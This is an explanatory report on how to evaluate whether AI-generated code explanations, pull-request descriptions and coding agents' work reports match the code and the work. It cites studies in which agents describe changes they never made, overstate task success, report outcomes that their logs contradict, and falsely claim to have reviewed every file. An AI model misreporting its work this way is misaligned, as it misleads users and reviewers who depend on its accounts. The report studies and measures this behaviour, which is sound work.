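# Evaluating AI-generated code together with its explanation

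## What does it mean for an explanation to match its code?

Evaluating AI-generated code together with its explanation means measuring whether the prose a language model writes about its code is accurate, covers what matters in the code and is useful to the reader. Models rarely deliver code alone. A function comes with a comment, a patch comes with a summary, and a coding agent (a model that edits files and runs commands on its own over many steps) ends its work with a message about what it did. The *artefact* is the thing a person can inspect or run, such as a function, a patch or a formal specification. The *explanation* is the prose that comes with it, and a *claim* is one checkable statement in the explanation.

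Much of this prose reaches its readers through pull requests. GitHub's *About pull requests* defines a pull request as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch of a project (a parallel version of it) into another. It includes a written description, the results of automated checks and a *diff*, which GitHub's glossary defines as the difference between two saved versions, with additions and removals marked. Although reviewers could read the whole diff, *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) describes agents' pull requests as largely black boxes and says reviewers have to rely on the descriptions to understand and assess the changes. Some developers may read only the explanation. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a style of work in which people state what they want and accept the generated code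 with little or no review.

### One function and four explanations

The Python function `clean_prices` keeps only the prices above zero, sorts them in ascending order and returns at most the first ten.

```python
def clean_prices(prices):
    valid = [p for p in prices if p > 0]
    valid.sort()
    return valid[:10]
```

From the list [4, 0, -2, 9, 1] it produces [1, 4, 9]. From twelve prices above zero it produces the ten lowest, and the other two disappear without notice. A model might deliver the function with any of these explanations:

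| Explanation | True claims | Behaviours covered | Where it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Keeps only prices above zero, sorts them in ascending order and returns at most the first ten." | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Nowhere |
| "Removes prices of zero or below and returns the rest in ascending order." | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Lists with eleven or more prices above zero |
| "Removes negative prices, sorts the others in ascending order and returns at most the first ten." | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Lists that contain a zero |
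| "Returns a list of prices." | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 | Nowhere, but it is nearly empty |

*Descriptive accuracy* is the degree to which an explanation's claims are true of the code as written, regardless of what the programmer or the model meant the code to do. A shopkeeper who trusts the harmless-looking words "the rest" and adds up the output to value a long stock list will get a figure that is too low, with no error message. In an older use of the term, *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) applied it to trained models rather than code, defining it as the degree to which an interpretation method captures the relationships that a machine-learning model has learned.

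*Coverage* is the share of the code's important behaviours that the explanation states. The table lists three: the filter, the order and the limit of ten. A false claim about a behaviour does not cover it, so "removes negative prices" does not count as covering the filter. Coverage depends heavily on which behaviours someone decides are important. In *DocPrism*, Xu, Wahab and colleagues (2025) ran a language model over 1,991 documented functions from 20 open-source projects. Given ordinary prompts to find inconsistencies, the model flagged 90 to 97 per cent of the functions, in large part because it treated every detail missing from the documentation as an inconsistency. For instance, one C++ function moves an iterator to the start of a list before reading from the list. Its documentation omits this, but a developer who calls the function doesn't need to know it. In `clean_prices`, the variable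 name `valid` is a similar detail, but every caller needs to know about the limit of ten.

Xu and colleagues' tool therefore sorts mismatches by type. An *over-promise* is documented behaviour that the code lacks, which would be the case if the comment on `clean_prices` mentioned a log of removed prices. A *direct mismatch* is a logical conflict between the comment and the code, such as "the rest" in the comment and a limit of ten in the code. Xu and colleagues treat both as correctness errors. An *under-promise* is code behaviour that the comment leaves out. This makes the comment incomplete at most, and the tool filters it out.

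*Clarity* is how easily the intended reader can understand and use the explanation. All four explanations in the table are easy to read. A fifth might be: "Yields the ordered prefix, of length min(10, n), of the strictly positive sub-multiset of cardinality n." This is true and covers all three behaviours, but most shopkeepers could not use it, although a mathematician might find it clear enough. In *Position*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2025) call for a similar quality, "cognitive alignment", meaning explanations that follow human patterns of reasoning closely enough for non-experts to evaluate the system's decisions without reading code.

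Good prose is not evidence that an explanation is accurate. In *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026), models learned to encode facts that a verifier had derived about a program, and they produced correct structured tags for those facts. Their written explanations were fluent but described a different algorithm. They gave the right time complexity (how running time grows with input size) in about 18 per cent of the reviewed examples, while a random choice among the three possible answers would have been right 33 per cent of the time.

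Rating forms do not always separate these qualities. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) has a model score code summaries from 1 to 5 for content adequacy, conciseness, and fluency and understandability. None of these criteria directly measures whether the summary is true. *Simple and Effective Baselines for Code Summarisation Evaluation* (Robinson and Kummerfeld, 2025) uses separate prompts for accuracy, adequacy (whether the summary has all the important information) and conciseness, but the model's scores barely changed between prompts. With each prompt, the scores correlated at about 0.6 with human ratings of adequacy and more weakly with human ratings of the other qualities. Defining the qualities separately is necessary but apparently not sufficient for measuring them separately.

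Finally, *consistency* is agreement between explanation and code, and it requires both descriptive accuracy and adequate coverage. The explanation "returns a list of prices" lacks adequate coverage, and "removes negative prices" is inaccurate. How much coverage is adequate depends on the use. Instructions for rebuilding the function need to include the limit of ten, but a one-line label in an index can omit it.

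### Explanations as sets of permitted results

Counting claims is convenient, but the count depends on how one divides a sentence into claims. A stricter approach avoids this by comparing sets of input-output pairs. Let *P* be the set of all pairs (*x*, *y*) that the code produces, and *E* the set of pairs that the explanation permits. The explanation is *accurate* if it permits every pair the code produces (*P* ⊆ *E*), and *complete* if it permits no other pair (*E* ⊆ *P*). When *E* = *P*, the explanation determines the function's output for every input.

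This formulation adapts four categories from Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, who needed comments of controlled quality for an experiment with programmers. Their comments described assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error when a function's output breaks a given condition. An *exact* comment allows just what the assertion allows. An *over-specified* comment is stricter than the assertion, an *under-specified* one is looser, and an *incorrect* one is too strict on some pairs and too loose on others. Putting the code in the place of the assertion gives:

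- exact: *E* = *P*, both accurate and complete;
- over-specified: *E* is a proper subset of *P*, complete but inaccurate;
- under-specified: *P* is a proper subset of *E*, accurate but incomplete;
- incorrect: neither set contains the other.

The explanation "Returns a list of prices" is under-specified. For the input [4, 0, -2, 9, 1], it permits the code's actual output, [1, 4, 9], but also [9, 4] and [500]. "Removes negative prices" is incorrect in the technical sense. For the same input, it excludes the actual output and permits [0, 1, 4, 9], which the code never produces, so one wrong word makes the explanation both inaccurate and incomplete. "Returns the rest" has the same defect when a list has eleven or more prices above zero, because the code doesn't return all of them.

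Over-specification means that an explanation is stricter than the code. `clean_prices` has exactly one output for each input, so an explanation can over-specify it only by allowing no output for some input. For example, no result can satisfy "Always returns ten prices, the lowest above zero, in ascending order" when a list has only three valid prices. An assertion often allows several outputs, so a comment on it can also be too strict by ruling out just some of them.

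The same set relations apply to formal specifications, which describe a program's behaviour in a notation that software can check. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and gives the example of a function `Max` that returns the largest element of an array. A specification that requires only a result no smaller than any element passes the verifier, but it would also permit 100 as the maximum of [3, 1, 4, 1, 5]. The extreme case is the condition `ensures true`, which every program satisfies and which is the formal counterpart of "returns a list of prices". The verifier proves that *P* ⊆ *E* but does not check whether *E* ⊆ *P*. *SpecRL* also describes a less obvious gap. Its `Max` specification applies only to non-empty arrays, so it permits any result for an empty one, although the code always returns -1 in that case. An explanation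 of `clean_prices` that began "given at least one valid price" would have the same gap.

Researchers on specifications usually write "sound" for what this report calls "accurate", but usage varies. Huang and colleagues, and Lahiri, call a specification sound if it accepts all correct behaviour and complete if it rejects all incorrect behaviour. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) reverses the terms, using completeness tests for what a specification should accept and soundness tests for what it should reject. To avoid confusion, this report uses "accurate" and "complete" as defined above.

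Input-output pairs don't capture everything a function does. If the second line of the function sorted the caller's own list with `prices.sort()` before the filter ran, every returned value would stay the same, but the caller's list would be in a new order. The pairs also leave out the type error that stops the function if a price arrives as text. *From Reading Code to Reading Spec* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a description that has fields for such behaviour as well as for purpose, inputs and outputs. These extra fields cover side effects and safety under parallel use, calls to other code, the data that the function reads or changes, and errors. The set formulation can cover most of this if *y* stands for everything observable after a run, including changed data and errors, but it cannot remove the vagueness of ordinary language. Someone still has to settle what "cleans the prices"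 permits before deciding whether *E* contains a pair. Kaufman and colleagues handled this by treating each comment as if it had a direct translation into an assertion.

### Four different comparisons

In a pull request, the explanation is the description and the code is the diff. Gong and colleagues found some descriptions that list changes absent from the diff and others that omit significant changes.

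Whether code matches its explanation is a separate question from whether it matches the request. Lahiri calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap", using the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one user wants [1, 2, 3, 4], with a single copy of each number, while another wants [1, 3, 4], with the repeated number removed entirely. Code for either reading can come with an accurate explanation and still be the wrong program for one of the two users.

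A *work report* is a coding agent's account of what it changed, ran, checked and achieved. Checking it means comparing it with the record of the work: the commands, their output and the successive versions of the files. Reading `clean_prices`, for example, can't show whether the claim "I ran the tests on `clean_prices` and they passed" is true. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required reports on both development cases, but the delivered file differed from every version the model had run. *AgentSWE* counts a builder's report as unsupported only if the records contradict it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) also counts claims that go beyond what the records establish, so the two studies' rates are not directly comparable.

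The remaining comparison is between the model's stated reasons and the reasoning that actually produced the code. Agreement between them is *reasoning faithfulness*. Xu, Feng and colleagues include it in a broader property, "semantic faithfulness", which requires a justification both to reflect the system's internal process and to be checkable against the code. A justification can meet one requirement without meeting the other. A model might describe the limit of ten correctly but say it chose ten to keep the list readable, when it had copied the number from an example.

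### Why agreement does not establish correctness

Suppose the request was for the ten lowest prices above zero, lowest first. `clean_prices` meets it. A faulty version with `p >= 0` in place of `p > 0` lets zeros through. Two of the explanations from the earlier table then fill all four combinations:

| | Explanation true of the code | Explanation false of the code |
|---|---|---|
| **Code meets the request** | `p > 0`, "keeps only prices above zero" | `p > 0`, "removes negative prices" |
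| **Code does not meet the request** | `p >= 0`, "removes negative prices" | `p >= 0`, "keeps only prices above zero" |

An accurate explanation of faulty code is useful, because a reader who knows what the code should do can spot the fault by reading the explanation. The bottom right cell is the dangerous one because the explanation there matches the request word for word, so a reader who compares only those two will approve the code. Language models do produce such explanations. Khatib (2026), in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, made small changes to human-written programs and checked whether a model's summaries reflected the new behaviour. On 150 altered samples, 49.3 per cent of the summaries were accurate, and the others often described the algorithm's evident purpose instead of what the altered code did.

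An agent's report on its work can also be wrong when the work is correct, or accurate when the work is incomplete or failed. One agent in Yang and colleagues' data correctly created four new to-do files but reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14, when the directory held 10. In *AgentSWE*, none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure conflicted with the record.

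A mismatch between code and its explanation doesn't show which one is wrong. Xu, Wahab and colleagues found a function that is documented as returning the highest index plus one, but whose code returns only the index. They argue that without knowing more about the project, nobody can tell whether the code is missing the addition or the documentation is wrong.

### Tests, judges and scores

The most common check on code is the *unit test*, a short program that runs one function on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected value. A test of `clean_prices` might supply [5, -1, 3] and expect [3, 5]. The function passes, but so would both the faulty version with `p >= 0` and a version with no limit of ten. Tests cover finitely many inputs, and as Lahiri notes, passing all of them does not guarantee correct behaviour on the others, though a single failure is enough to show that the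 code and the expectation disagree.

Prose needs another kind of check, and many studies use a *model judge*, a language model that grades an output. Robinson and Kummerfeld's judge rates a summary against the code it describes, with or without a human-written summary for comparison. The version without the human-written summary is a *reference-free metric*, so it can grade explanations of code that no person has described.

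Tools that flag false explanations need grading too. Imagine 100 explanations, of which ten contain a false claim, and a detector that flags eight, six of them rightly. Its *precision*, the share of its flags that are right, is 6/8 or 0.75. Its *recall*, the share of the false explanations that it finds, is 6/10 or 0.6. *F1* combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

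which here comes to 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A detector that flagged all 100 explanations would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.1. The ordinary average of those is 0.55, a respectable figure for a useless tool, while F1 is 0.18.

Yang and colleagues' detector identifies unfaithful claims in work reports with a precision of 90.93 per cent and a recall of 86.98 per cent, for an F1 of 88.91. Its F1 on faithful claims, which are far more numerous and easier to get right, is 97.21. The headline figure of 93.06 is the *macro-F1*, the plain average of these two F1 scores, so it somewhat overstates how well the detector catches unfaithful claims.

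Recall is harder to measure than precision because it requires knowing what the detector missed. On their main collection of functions, Xu, Wahab and colleagues checked by hand only pairs of code and documentation that their tool had flagged, spending five to fifteen minutes on each. They could therefore calculate precision, which was 0.63, but not recall.

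## How often do coding agents misdescribe their code and their work?

Estimates range from under 2 per cent to over a third, largely because researchers have checked different kinds of text against different kinds of evidence. Gong and colleagues scored 23,247 pull request descriptions for consistency with their diffs and classed 1.7 per cent as highly inconsistent. Yang and colleagues checked 435 work reports against records of the work and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24 per cent of them.

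### Pull request descriptions

Gong and colleagues took their pull requests from AIDev, a public dataset of requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. They kept only requests that were merged or closed without merging, in projects with more than 100 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users). The requests came from five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code.

Nobody could read so many requests by hand, so Gong and colleagues gave each one a similarity score between 0 and 1:

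*s* = 0.3 *s*<sub>s</sub> + 0.4 *s*<sub>f</sub> + 0.3 *s*<sub>t</sub>

- *Scope adequacy* (*s*<sub>s</sub>) is whether the length of the description suits the amount of changed code.
- *File-type consistency* (*s*<sub>f</sub>) is whether the diff touches the kinds of file that the description mentions, such as tests or documentation.
- *Task-type alignment* (*s*<sub>t</sub>) is whether the wording suits the type of task, such as a bug fix or a new feature.

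To choose a threshold, two of the researchers labelled 600 requests as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. Their agreement was close, with a kappa of 0.892 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). A threshold of 0.61 gave the best F1 for finding misaligned requests, with partially aligned ones counted as aligned. Because of how the signals are weighted, a zero on file-type consistency caps the total at 0.60, so the request is always flagged. A description that claims new tests when the diff has none could score that zero. A zero on either of the other signals still allows a total of 0.70.

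In all, 406 requests fell below the threshold. The rate varied about twentyfold between agents:

| Agent | Pull requests | Flagged | Share flagged | Flagged requests accepted | Other requests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 234 | 8.7% | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 31 | 4.5% | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 2 | 0.9% | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 128 | 0.8% | 62.5% | 87.2% |
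| Devin | 2,891 | 11 | 0.4% | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| All | 23,247 | 406 | 1.7% | 28.3% | 80.0% |

Gong and colleagues also sorted mismatches into eight types, using 432 requests that people had labelled partially aligned or misaligned. This is a different set from the 406 flagged requests. In 45.4 per cent of the 432, the description claimed changes that the agent had not made, a failure of descriptive accuracy that they call "phantom changes". Another 22.0 per cent left out significant changes, which is a failure of coverage, and 18.8 per cent had placeholder or boilerplate text. The mix varied by agent. Phantom changes made up 74.0 per cent of Copilot's mismatches, but Cursor's most common fault, at 52.8 per cent, was understating the scope of a change.

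Projects accepted 28.3 per cent of the flagged requests and 80.0 per cent of the others. The flagged requests that were accepted took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16.0 hours for the other accepted requests.

### How reliable the 1.7 per cent figure is

On the 600 labelled requests, the score had a precision of 0.742 and a recall of 0.548, so it missed nearly half of the misaligned descriptions. These figures correspond to about 31 flags, 23 of them correct, in a sample with 42 misaligned requests. If the same precision and recall held for the whole dataset, about 301 of the 406 flags would be correct and about 550 requests, or 2.4 per cent, would be misaligned.

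The true rate may well be higher than 1.7 per cent, even by the study's own strict definition. Gong and colleagues stratified their sample by score, and about 5 per cent of it fell below the threshold, compared with 1.7 per cent of the full dataset. Each mismatch that the score missed in the sample therefore represents more requests in the full dataset than each one it caught. If the unflagged requests in the sample were typical of all unflagged requests, the overall rate would be about 4.6 per cent, though this estimate is rough.

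The score also misses many false statements, because none of its three signals involves working out what the code does. Suppose a pull request added `clean_prices` to a project. The descriptions "keeps only prices above zero" and "removes negative prices" would get nearly the same score, although only one is true, because they have similar lengths, mention no files and suit the same type of task. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may miss subtle mismatches and penalise short, accurate descriptions.

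They also compared the meanings of descriptions and code changes using a small *embedding model*, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. Such a model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. This method flagged 60.0 per cent of all pull requests. In the labelled sample, it found 78.6 per cent of the misaligned requests, but only 8.3 per cent of its flags were right. Flagging a request only when both methods agreed lowered the overall rate to 1.4 per cent, but found only 45.2 per cent of the misaligned requests. The estimated rate for the same pull requests can therefore range from 1.4 to 60 per cent depending on the method, although the human labels give good reason to dismiss the highest figure.

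Copilot produced 234 of the 406 flagged requests. According to *GitHub Copilot coding agent*, in the documentation for Microsoft's VS Code editor, the agent opens a pull request immediately with an empty *commit* (a saved set of changes) and adds the code later. GitHub says the agent pushes its changes to a draft request and updates the description while it works. The description may therefore list planned work that the diff doesn't contain if a run fails or a developer closes the request early.

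Abandoned drafts would explain why phantom changes dominate Copilot's mismatches and why projects accepted only 8 of its 234 flagged requests. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for markers such as "[WIP]", for work in progress. Some descriptions may also have gone out of date during review. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent keeps pull request titles and bodies up to date* (2025) shows that the agent began revising titles and descriptions in response to feedback only at the end of July 2025, the last month in the dataset. It is unclear how many of the 234 were unfinished drafts. All 234 descriptions were inconsistent with their diffs, but a draft with an empty diff is unlikely to mislead a reviewer.

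Without Copilot, the flagged share drops to 172 of 20,572 requests, or 0.8 per cent. The gap in acceptance also shrinks, from 52 percentage points to about 20. Projects accepted 107 of the 172 flagged requests, or 62 per cent, compared with about 82.5 per cent of the unflagged ones. Among the four remaining agents, the difference was statistically significant only for Codex, and the other three had few flagged requests.

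When Gong and colleagues used a regression to control for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, flagged requests were still less likely to be accepted and took longer to merge. Bad descriptions may not be the cause, since a failed run could produce both a misleading description and poor code. The longer wait also doesn't show that reviewers did more work. The roughly 40 hours per request that Gong and colleagues call wasted are elapsed time, and flagged requests received slightly fewer reviews and comments than the others.

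### Text similarity and the comparison with people

Two other studies of AIDev compared agents with human developers, using text similarity instead of labelled mismatches. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared descriptions with diffs in 24,014 merged pull requests by agents and 5,081 by people. TF-IDF similarity, which counts shared words and gives rare words more weight, averaged 0.12 for agents and 0.10 for people, where 1 would mean identical wording. Similarity measured with CodeBERT, an embedding model trained on code and ordinary language, averaged 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people.

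Neither the low scores nor the high ones show whether the descriptions are accurate. An accurate description may share few words with the code, such as "sorts the prices" for `valid.sort()`. The CodeBERT scores are hard to interpret because they barely vary. Half of the agents' scores lie between 0.914 and 0.961, and the lowest is 0.72. Ogenrwot and Businge do not compare them with scores for descriptions paired with unrelated diffs, so 0.94 could reflect a close match or the model's usual score for any description and any code. They also studied only merged requests, whereas 291 of the 406 requests that Gong and colleagues flagged were never merged.

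Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found that agents scored higher than people on commit messages but slightly lower on pull request descriptions. A pull request can contain several commits, each with its own short message. For commit messages, they had a model write a new message from the diff and measured how similar the original was to it. The median similarity was 0.72 for agents and 0.68 for people. For whole pull requests, they compared the description with the commit messages, and the similarity was 0.86 for agents and 0.88 for people.

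The comparison for whole pull requests sets the description against the commit message without checking either against the code, so an agent that invented a change and mentioned it in both would score well. This is closer to a test of whether the agent's account is internally consistent. The difference between agents and people was also small.

Neither study gives an error rate, but both compare agents with people, and Gong and colleagues do not. On these measures, agents' descriptions seem to match their changes about as closely as people's do. All three studies cover agents from December 2024 to July 2025, the period Pham and Ghaleb give for the agents' requests, so the results may not hold for current agents.

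### Errors that users notice in work reports

Users often discover wrong claims in an agent's work report when they try the result. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 real sessions for moments when a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. A language model found 16,118 such episodes, and human reviewers confirmed 93 per cent of a sample of 200 as genuine.

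Agents had misreported their own work in 22.58 per cent of the episodes. This is a share of developers' complaints, not of all agent reports, and it grew over time even as the overall rate of episodes fell. It amounts to about 3,640 episodes, so at most 18 per cent of the sessions contained one. Tang and colleagues could count an error only if the developer noticed it and objected in the conversation, which leaves out cases where developers quietly fixed the code themselves.

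Yang and colleagues used 1,221 of these annotations as a starting point for classifying the errors. The underlying sessions came from SWE-chat, a collection of logs from developers who had agreed to share them. Yang and colleagues kept cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the problem. They could compare 339 of the disputed claims with adequate records, and sorted them into four categories:

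| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | An agent changed one form and reported "All changes are in place", but other controls on the same page still worked the old way. |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | An agent reported "All clean" from a line of output that showed only that a code check had run. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | An agent blamed one audio function for a silent player, although no test had isolated it as the cause. |
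| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | An agent reported a new fix as "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for an older version. |

The numbers add up to more than 339 because some claims belong to two categories. They include only errors that users noticed and agents admitted. Users can probably spot a failed fix more easily than a wrong explanation of why something broke, so overstated success may make up a smaller share of all errors than of the errors counted here.

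One user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables, and told the user that this ensured they would exist before other parts of the program needed them. After restarting the server, the user got the same errors. When challenged, the agent re-examined the routine and found that it discarded any chunk of SQL (the language of database commands) that began with a comment, which every chunk did. The agent had made the change it described but was wrong about the effect.

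**A push to the wrong place.** Another agent had to update an existing pull request. It merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But the pull request was linked to a branch in a contributor's *fork*, a separate copy of the project, and the agent had uploaded its work to a new branch in the main project. The tests could not detect this mistake. The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. After another failed attempt, the agent found the mistake, uploaded the work to the fork and confirmed that the conflicts were gone.

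In both cases, real work made a false conclusion look credible. This pattern was common. In 56 of the 339 claims, an agent treated a real edit or a limited check as proof of some further result. In another 71, the code failed under a condition the agent had said it would handle.

Clearing up a disputed claim took an average of 4.29 further messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent activity. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.57 minutes, because a few cases took much longer, with a tenth needing more than about 32 minutes. These times exclude time the agent spent waiting for the user, so they don't measure how much of the user's time was lost. They include repairs to the code as well as corrections to the report.

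Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28 per cent of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90 per cent in other sessions. Some of that difference arises because every case begins with a complaint, but the figure was still 30.71 per cent when those first complaints were excluded. Yang and colleagues caution that the failing software, as well as the false report, may have annoyed users.

### How many work reports contain an unfaithful claim

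Cases that begin with a complaint can't show how common the problem is, so Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 500 sessions. They took one report from each session that had a suitable one, which gave them 435 reports. One researcher compared each report with the conversation and the tool records up to that point, and another verified the labels. They found unfaithful claims in 162 reports, or 37.24 per cent. Of these, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

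An unfaithful claim is not necessarily false, since the label also covers claims that go beyond what the records support. For example, one agent tested a plugin with a simulated version of the program it belonged to, then assured the user that the plugin would start normally. The plugin hung, but the claim would have been unsupported even if the plugin had worked. The lack of a test was not enough for a claim to be labelled unfaithful, and Yang and colleagues left a claim unresolved if the relevant evidence was missing. The 37.24 per cent may therefore include some true claims and miss false ones that can't be detected from the records.

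With 435 reports, the margin of sampling error is about 4.5 percentage points in either direction. A bigger uncertainty is how far the result applies elsewhere, since SWE-chat contains public projects by early adopters. Yang and colleagues say that failed sessions may also be underrepresented because abandoned work often leaves no published log. They present the figure as describing their sample, not as an estimate for all coding agents.

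### Detecting unfaithful claims automatically

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model receives a complete work report and the record of everything before it. It picks out the checkable claims and compares each one with the record, using the four error categories as a guide to what might be wrong. It then labels each claim faithful or unfaithful and gives its evidence and reasons. It doesn't see later messages, so a user's complaint can't reveal which claims are unfaithful.

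The baseline was the same model with the same material and a simple request to find any unfaithful claims. Its macro-F1 was 80.42 per cent, compared with FaithDetector's 93.06. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports, and the published scores imply that 484 of these claims were unfaithful:

| | Unfaithful claims caught | Unfaithful claims missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 | 63 | 42 |
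| Baseline | 289 | 195 | 78 |

In one report, an agent described a list as having "infinite scroll", meaning that more entries load as the user scrolls, but the code had a "Load more" button. FaithDetector caught the difference and the baseline did not. FaithDetector can also be too strict. It flagged a claim that installing a project's packages had created a certain file, because the agent never checked that the file existed. The human annotators accepted the claim because the installation normally creates that file.

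The comparison does not show that the error categories caused the improvement. FaithDetector must judge each claim separately, while the baseline was asked an open question, and the scoring counted any claim the baseline didn't mention as one it had judged faithful. A claim-by-claim prompt without the categories might have narrowed the gap. Yang and colleagues also tested FaithDetector only on SWE-chat, which supplied the cases they used to develop it, although they excluded the development sessions from the test.

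### False claims of completion

*AgentSWE* tests coding agents' claims that they completed harder work. These agents, called builders, create a new agent from a written request, add features to an existing agent or improve an agent's benchmark score. Researchers compared the builders' final reports with their actions, their files and the feedback they received. The records contradicted 6 of the 42 reports on newly created agents and 3 of the 19 reports on improved ones.

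Of the 61 reports, nine (14.8 per cent) were contradicted. All nine were among the 40 that claimed success, so the rate among those 40 was 22.5 per cent. In one, Qwen3.6 said that its web research agent was complete and validated, and that every citation led to a source. One round earlier, a judge had given the agent 5 points out of 100 on both test cases and found no matching citations. In another, GPT-5.5 described improvements from a version that it had not delivered.

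These rates are low considering how badly the delivered agents performed. On the creation tasks, the best builder's agents averaged only 19.1 out of 100 when researchers tested them on new cases. However, *AgentSWE* does not fault a builder that truthfully reports success on its two practice cases, even if its agent fails on everything else. Such a report could still badly mislead users about what they had received.

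The agents that the builders modified also made false claims. In 13 of the 33 runs that added features and delivered a result, the modified agent reported an outcome that its own logs or files contradicted in at least one test. One agent reported applying a change exactly once, but the log showed that it had never applied it.

### False claims about unread files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studied the simpler claim that an agent has read the files it was asked to review. The agents wrote short reviews of existing material and did not have to produce code. Three of the five tasks involved reviewing code, one involved mathematical proofs and one a software team's backlog. The results therefore concern how agents report their work on review tasks, and do not show how often agents misdescribe code they have written.

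The test was lenient, since a file counted as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the output of the agent's tools. Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9 per cent). They admitted this in only 152 of those runs. In 409 (52.8 per cent), they explicitly claimed a complete review, and in the other 213 they didn't mention that the review was incomplete. Smyth and colleagues classify both of these groups, together 80.4 per cent of the incomplete reviews, as misleading.

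Some explicit claims were flagrantly false. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full. Omissions were subtler. GPT-5.6-terra correctly reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a program, but did not say that it had left 85 of them unopened. Its statement suggests a thorough review, and checking individual claims for accuracy would not reveal the omission.

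Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the material, and agents that left files unread missed more of them. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 per cent, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed 76.8 per cent, but their users knew that the review had gaps.

In a further experiment, Smyth and colleagues required some agents to share the work with subagents and prohibited others from doing so. With subagents, 195 of 600 reviews were incomplete, compared with 342 of 600 without them. A larger share of the incomplete reviews were misleading (93.8 per cent, compared with 80.7 per cent), but misleading reviews still made up a smaller share of all runs, at about 31 per cent compared with 46 per cent. Subagents helped because they read more of the files, not because the agents became more candid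 about what they had missed.

The rates depend heavily on the tasks. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and spread the evidence across files, partly because simpler material did not reliably produce the behaviour. They warn against applying the results to all agent work.

### Why 1.7 per cent and 37 per cent do not conflict

| Study | Rate | Share of what | Evidence | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
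| Gong and colleagues | 1.7% | Pull requests | The diff | The description as a whole scores below 0.61 |
| *AgentSWE* | 14.8% | Builders' final reports | Actions, files and feedback | The records contradict a claim of completion |
| Tang and colleagues | 22.58% | Episodes in which a developer objected | The conversation | The agent misreported its own work |
| Smyth and colleagues | 35.9% | All review runs | Text that reached the agent | The agent falsely claims a complete review |
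| Yang and colleagues | 37.24% | Work reports | The conversation and tool records | At least one claim is contradicted or unsupported |

Gong and colleagues judged each description as a whole and counted partially aligned ones as aligned. Yang and colleagues counted a report as unfaithful if even one of its claims was. The reports in their detection test had nearly six claims each on average, and about one claim in five was unfaithful. If the unfaithful claims had been spread at random, they would have affected nearly three-quarters of the reports. The actual share was about half that because unfaithful claims tended to occur in the same reports. A pull request with one false sentence among several true ones could easily be counted as aligned under the first method but unfaithful under the second.

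The studies also checked different claims against different evidence. A diff doesn't show whether the tests passed, whether the server started or which version is running. In the database case, a pull request description that read "adds calls to create the missing tables" would match the diff, so there would be no mismatch for the score to flag. The agent's claim that the tables would now exist was false, but finding that out required either reading the routine closely or restarting the server. Overstated success, the largest category in Yang and colleagues' study, mostly consists of claims like this one.

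The two studies also cover different agents and dates. Codex wrote 72 per cent of the pull requests in Gong and colleagues' study and Claude Code less than 1 per cent, and all were from before August 2025. SWE-chat covers January to April 2026, and Tang and colleagues attribute 94.9 per cent of its annotated responses to Claude models. These differences could have produced different rates even if the methods had been identical, so the gap between the rates is weak evidence about whether agents have become less accurate or whether one company's agents are more accurate than another's.

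## How can an explanation be scored claim by claim?

Checking an explanation one claim at a time can show where it is false. For many years, researchers on code summarisation (automatically writing short descriptions of code) mostly used an easier method, measuring how closely a machine-written summary resembled a *reference*, a human-written summary of the same code.

### Similarity to a human-written summary

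Two common scores, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and phrases that a generated text has in common with a reference. *Improved Code Summarization via a Graph Neural Network* (2020) describes BLEU as a kind of precision, the share of the generated text that appears in the reference. ROUGE is closer to recall, the share of the reference that appears in the generated text.

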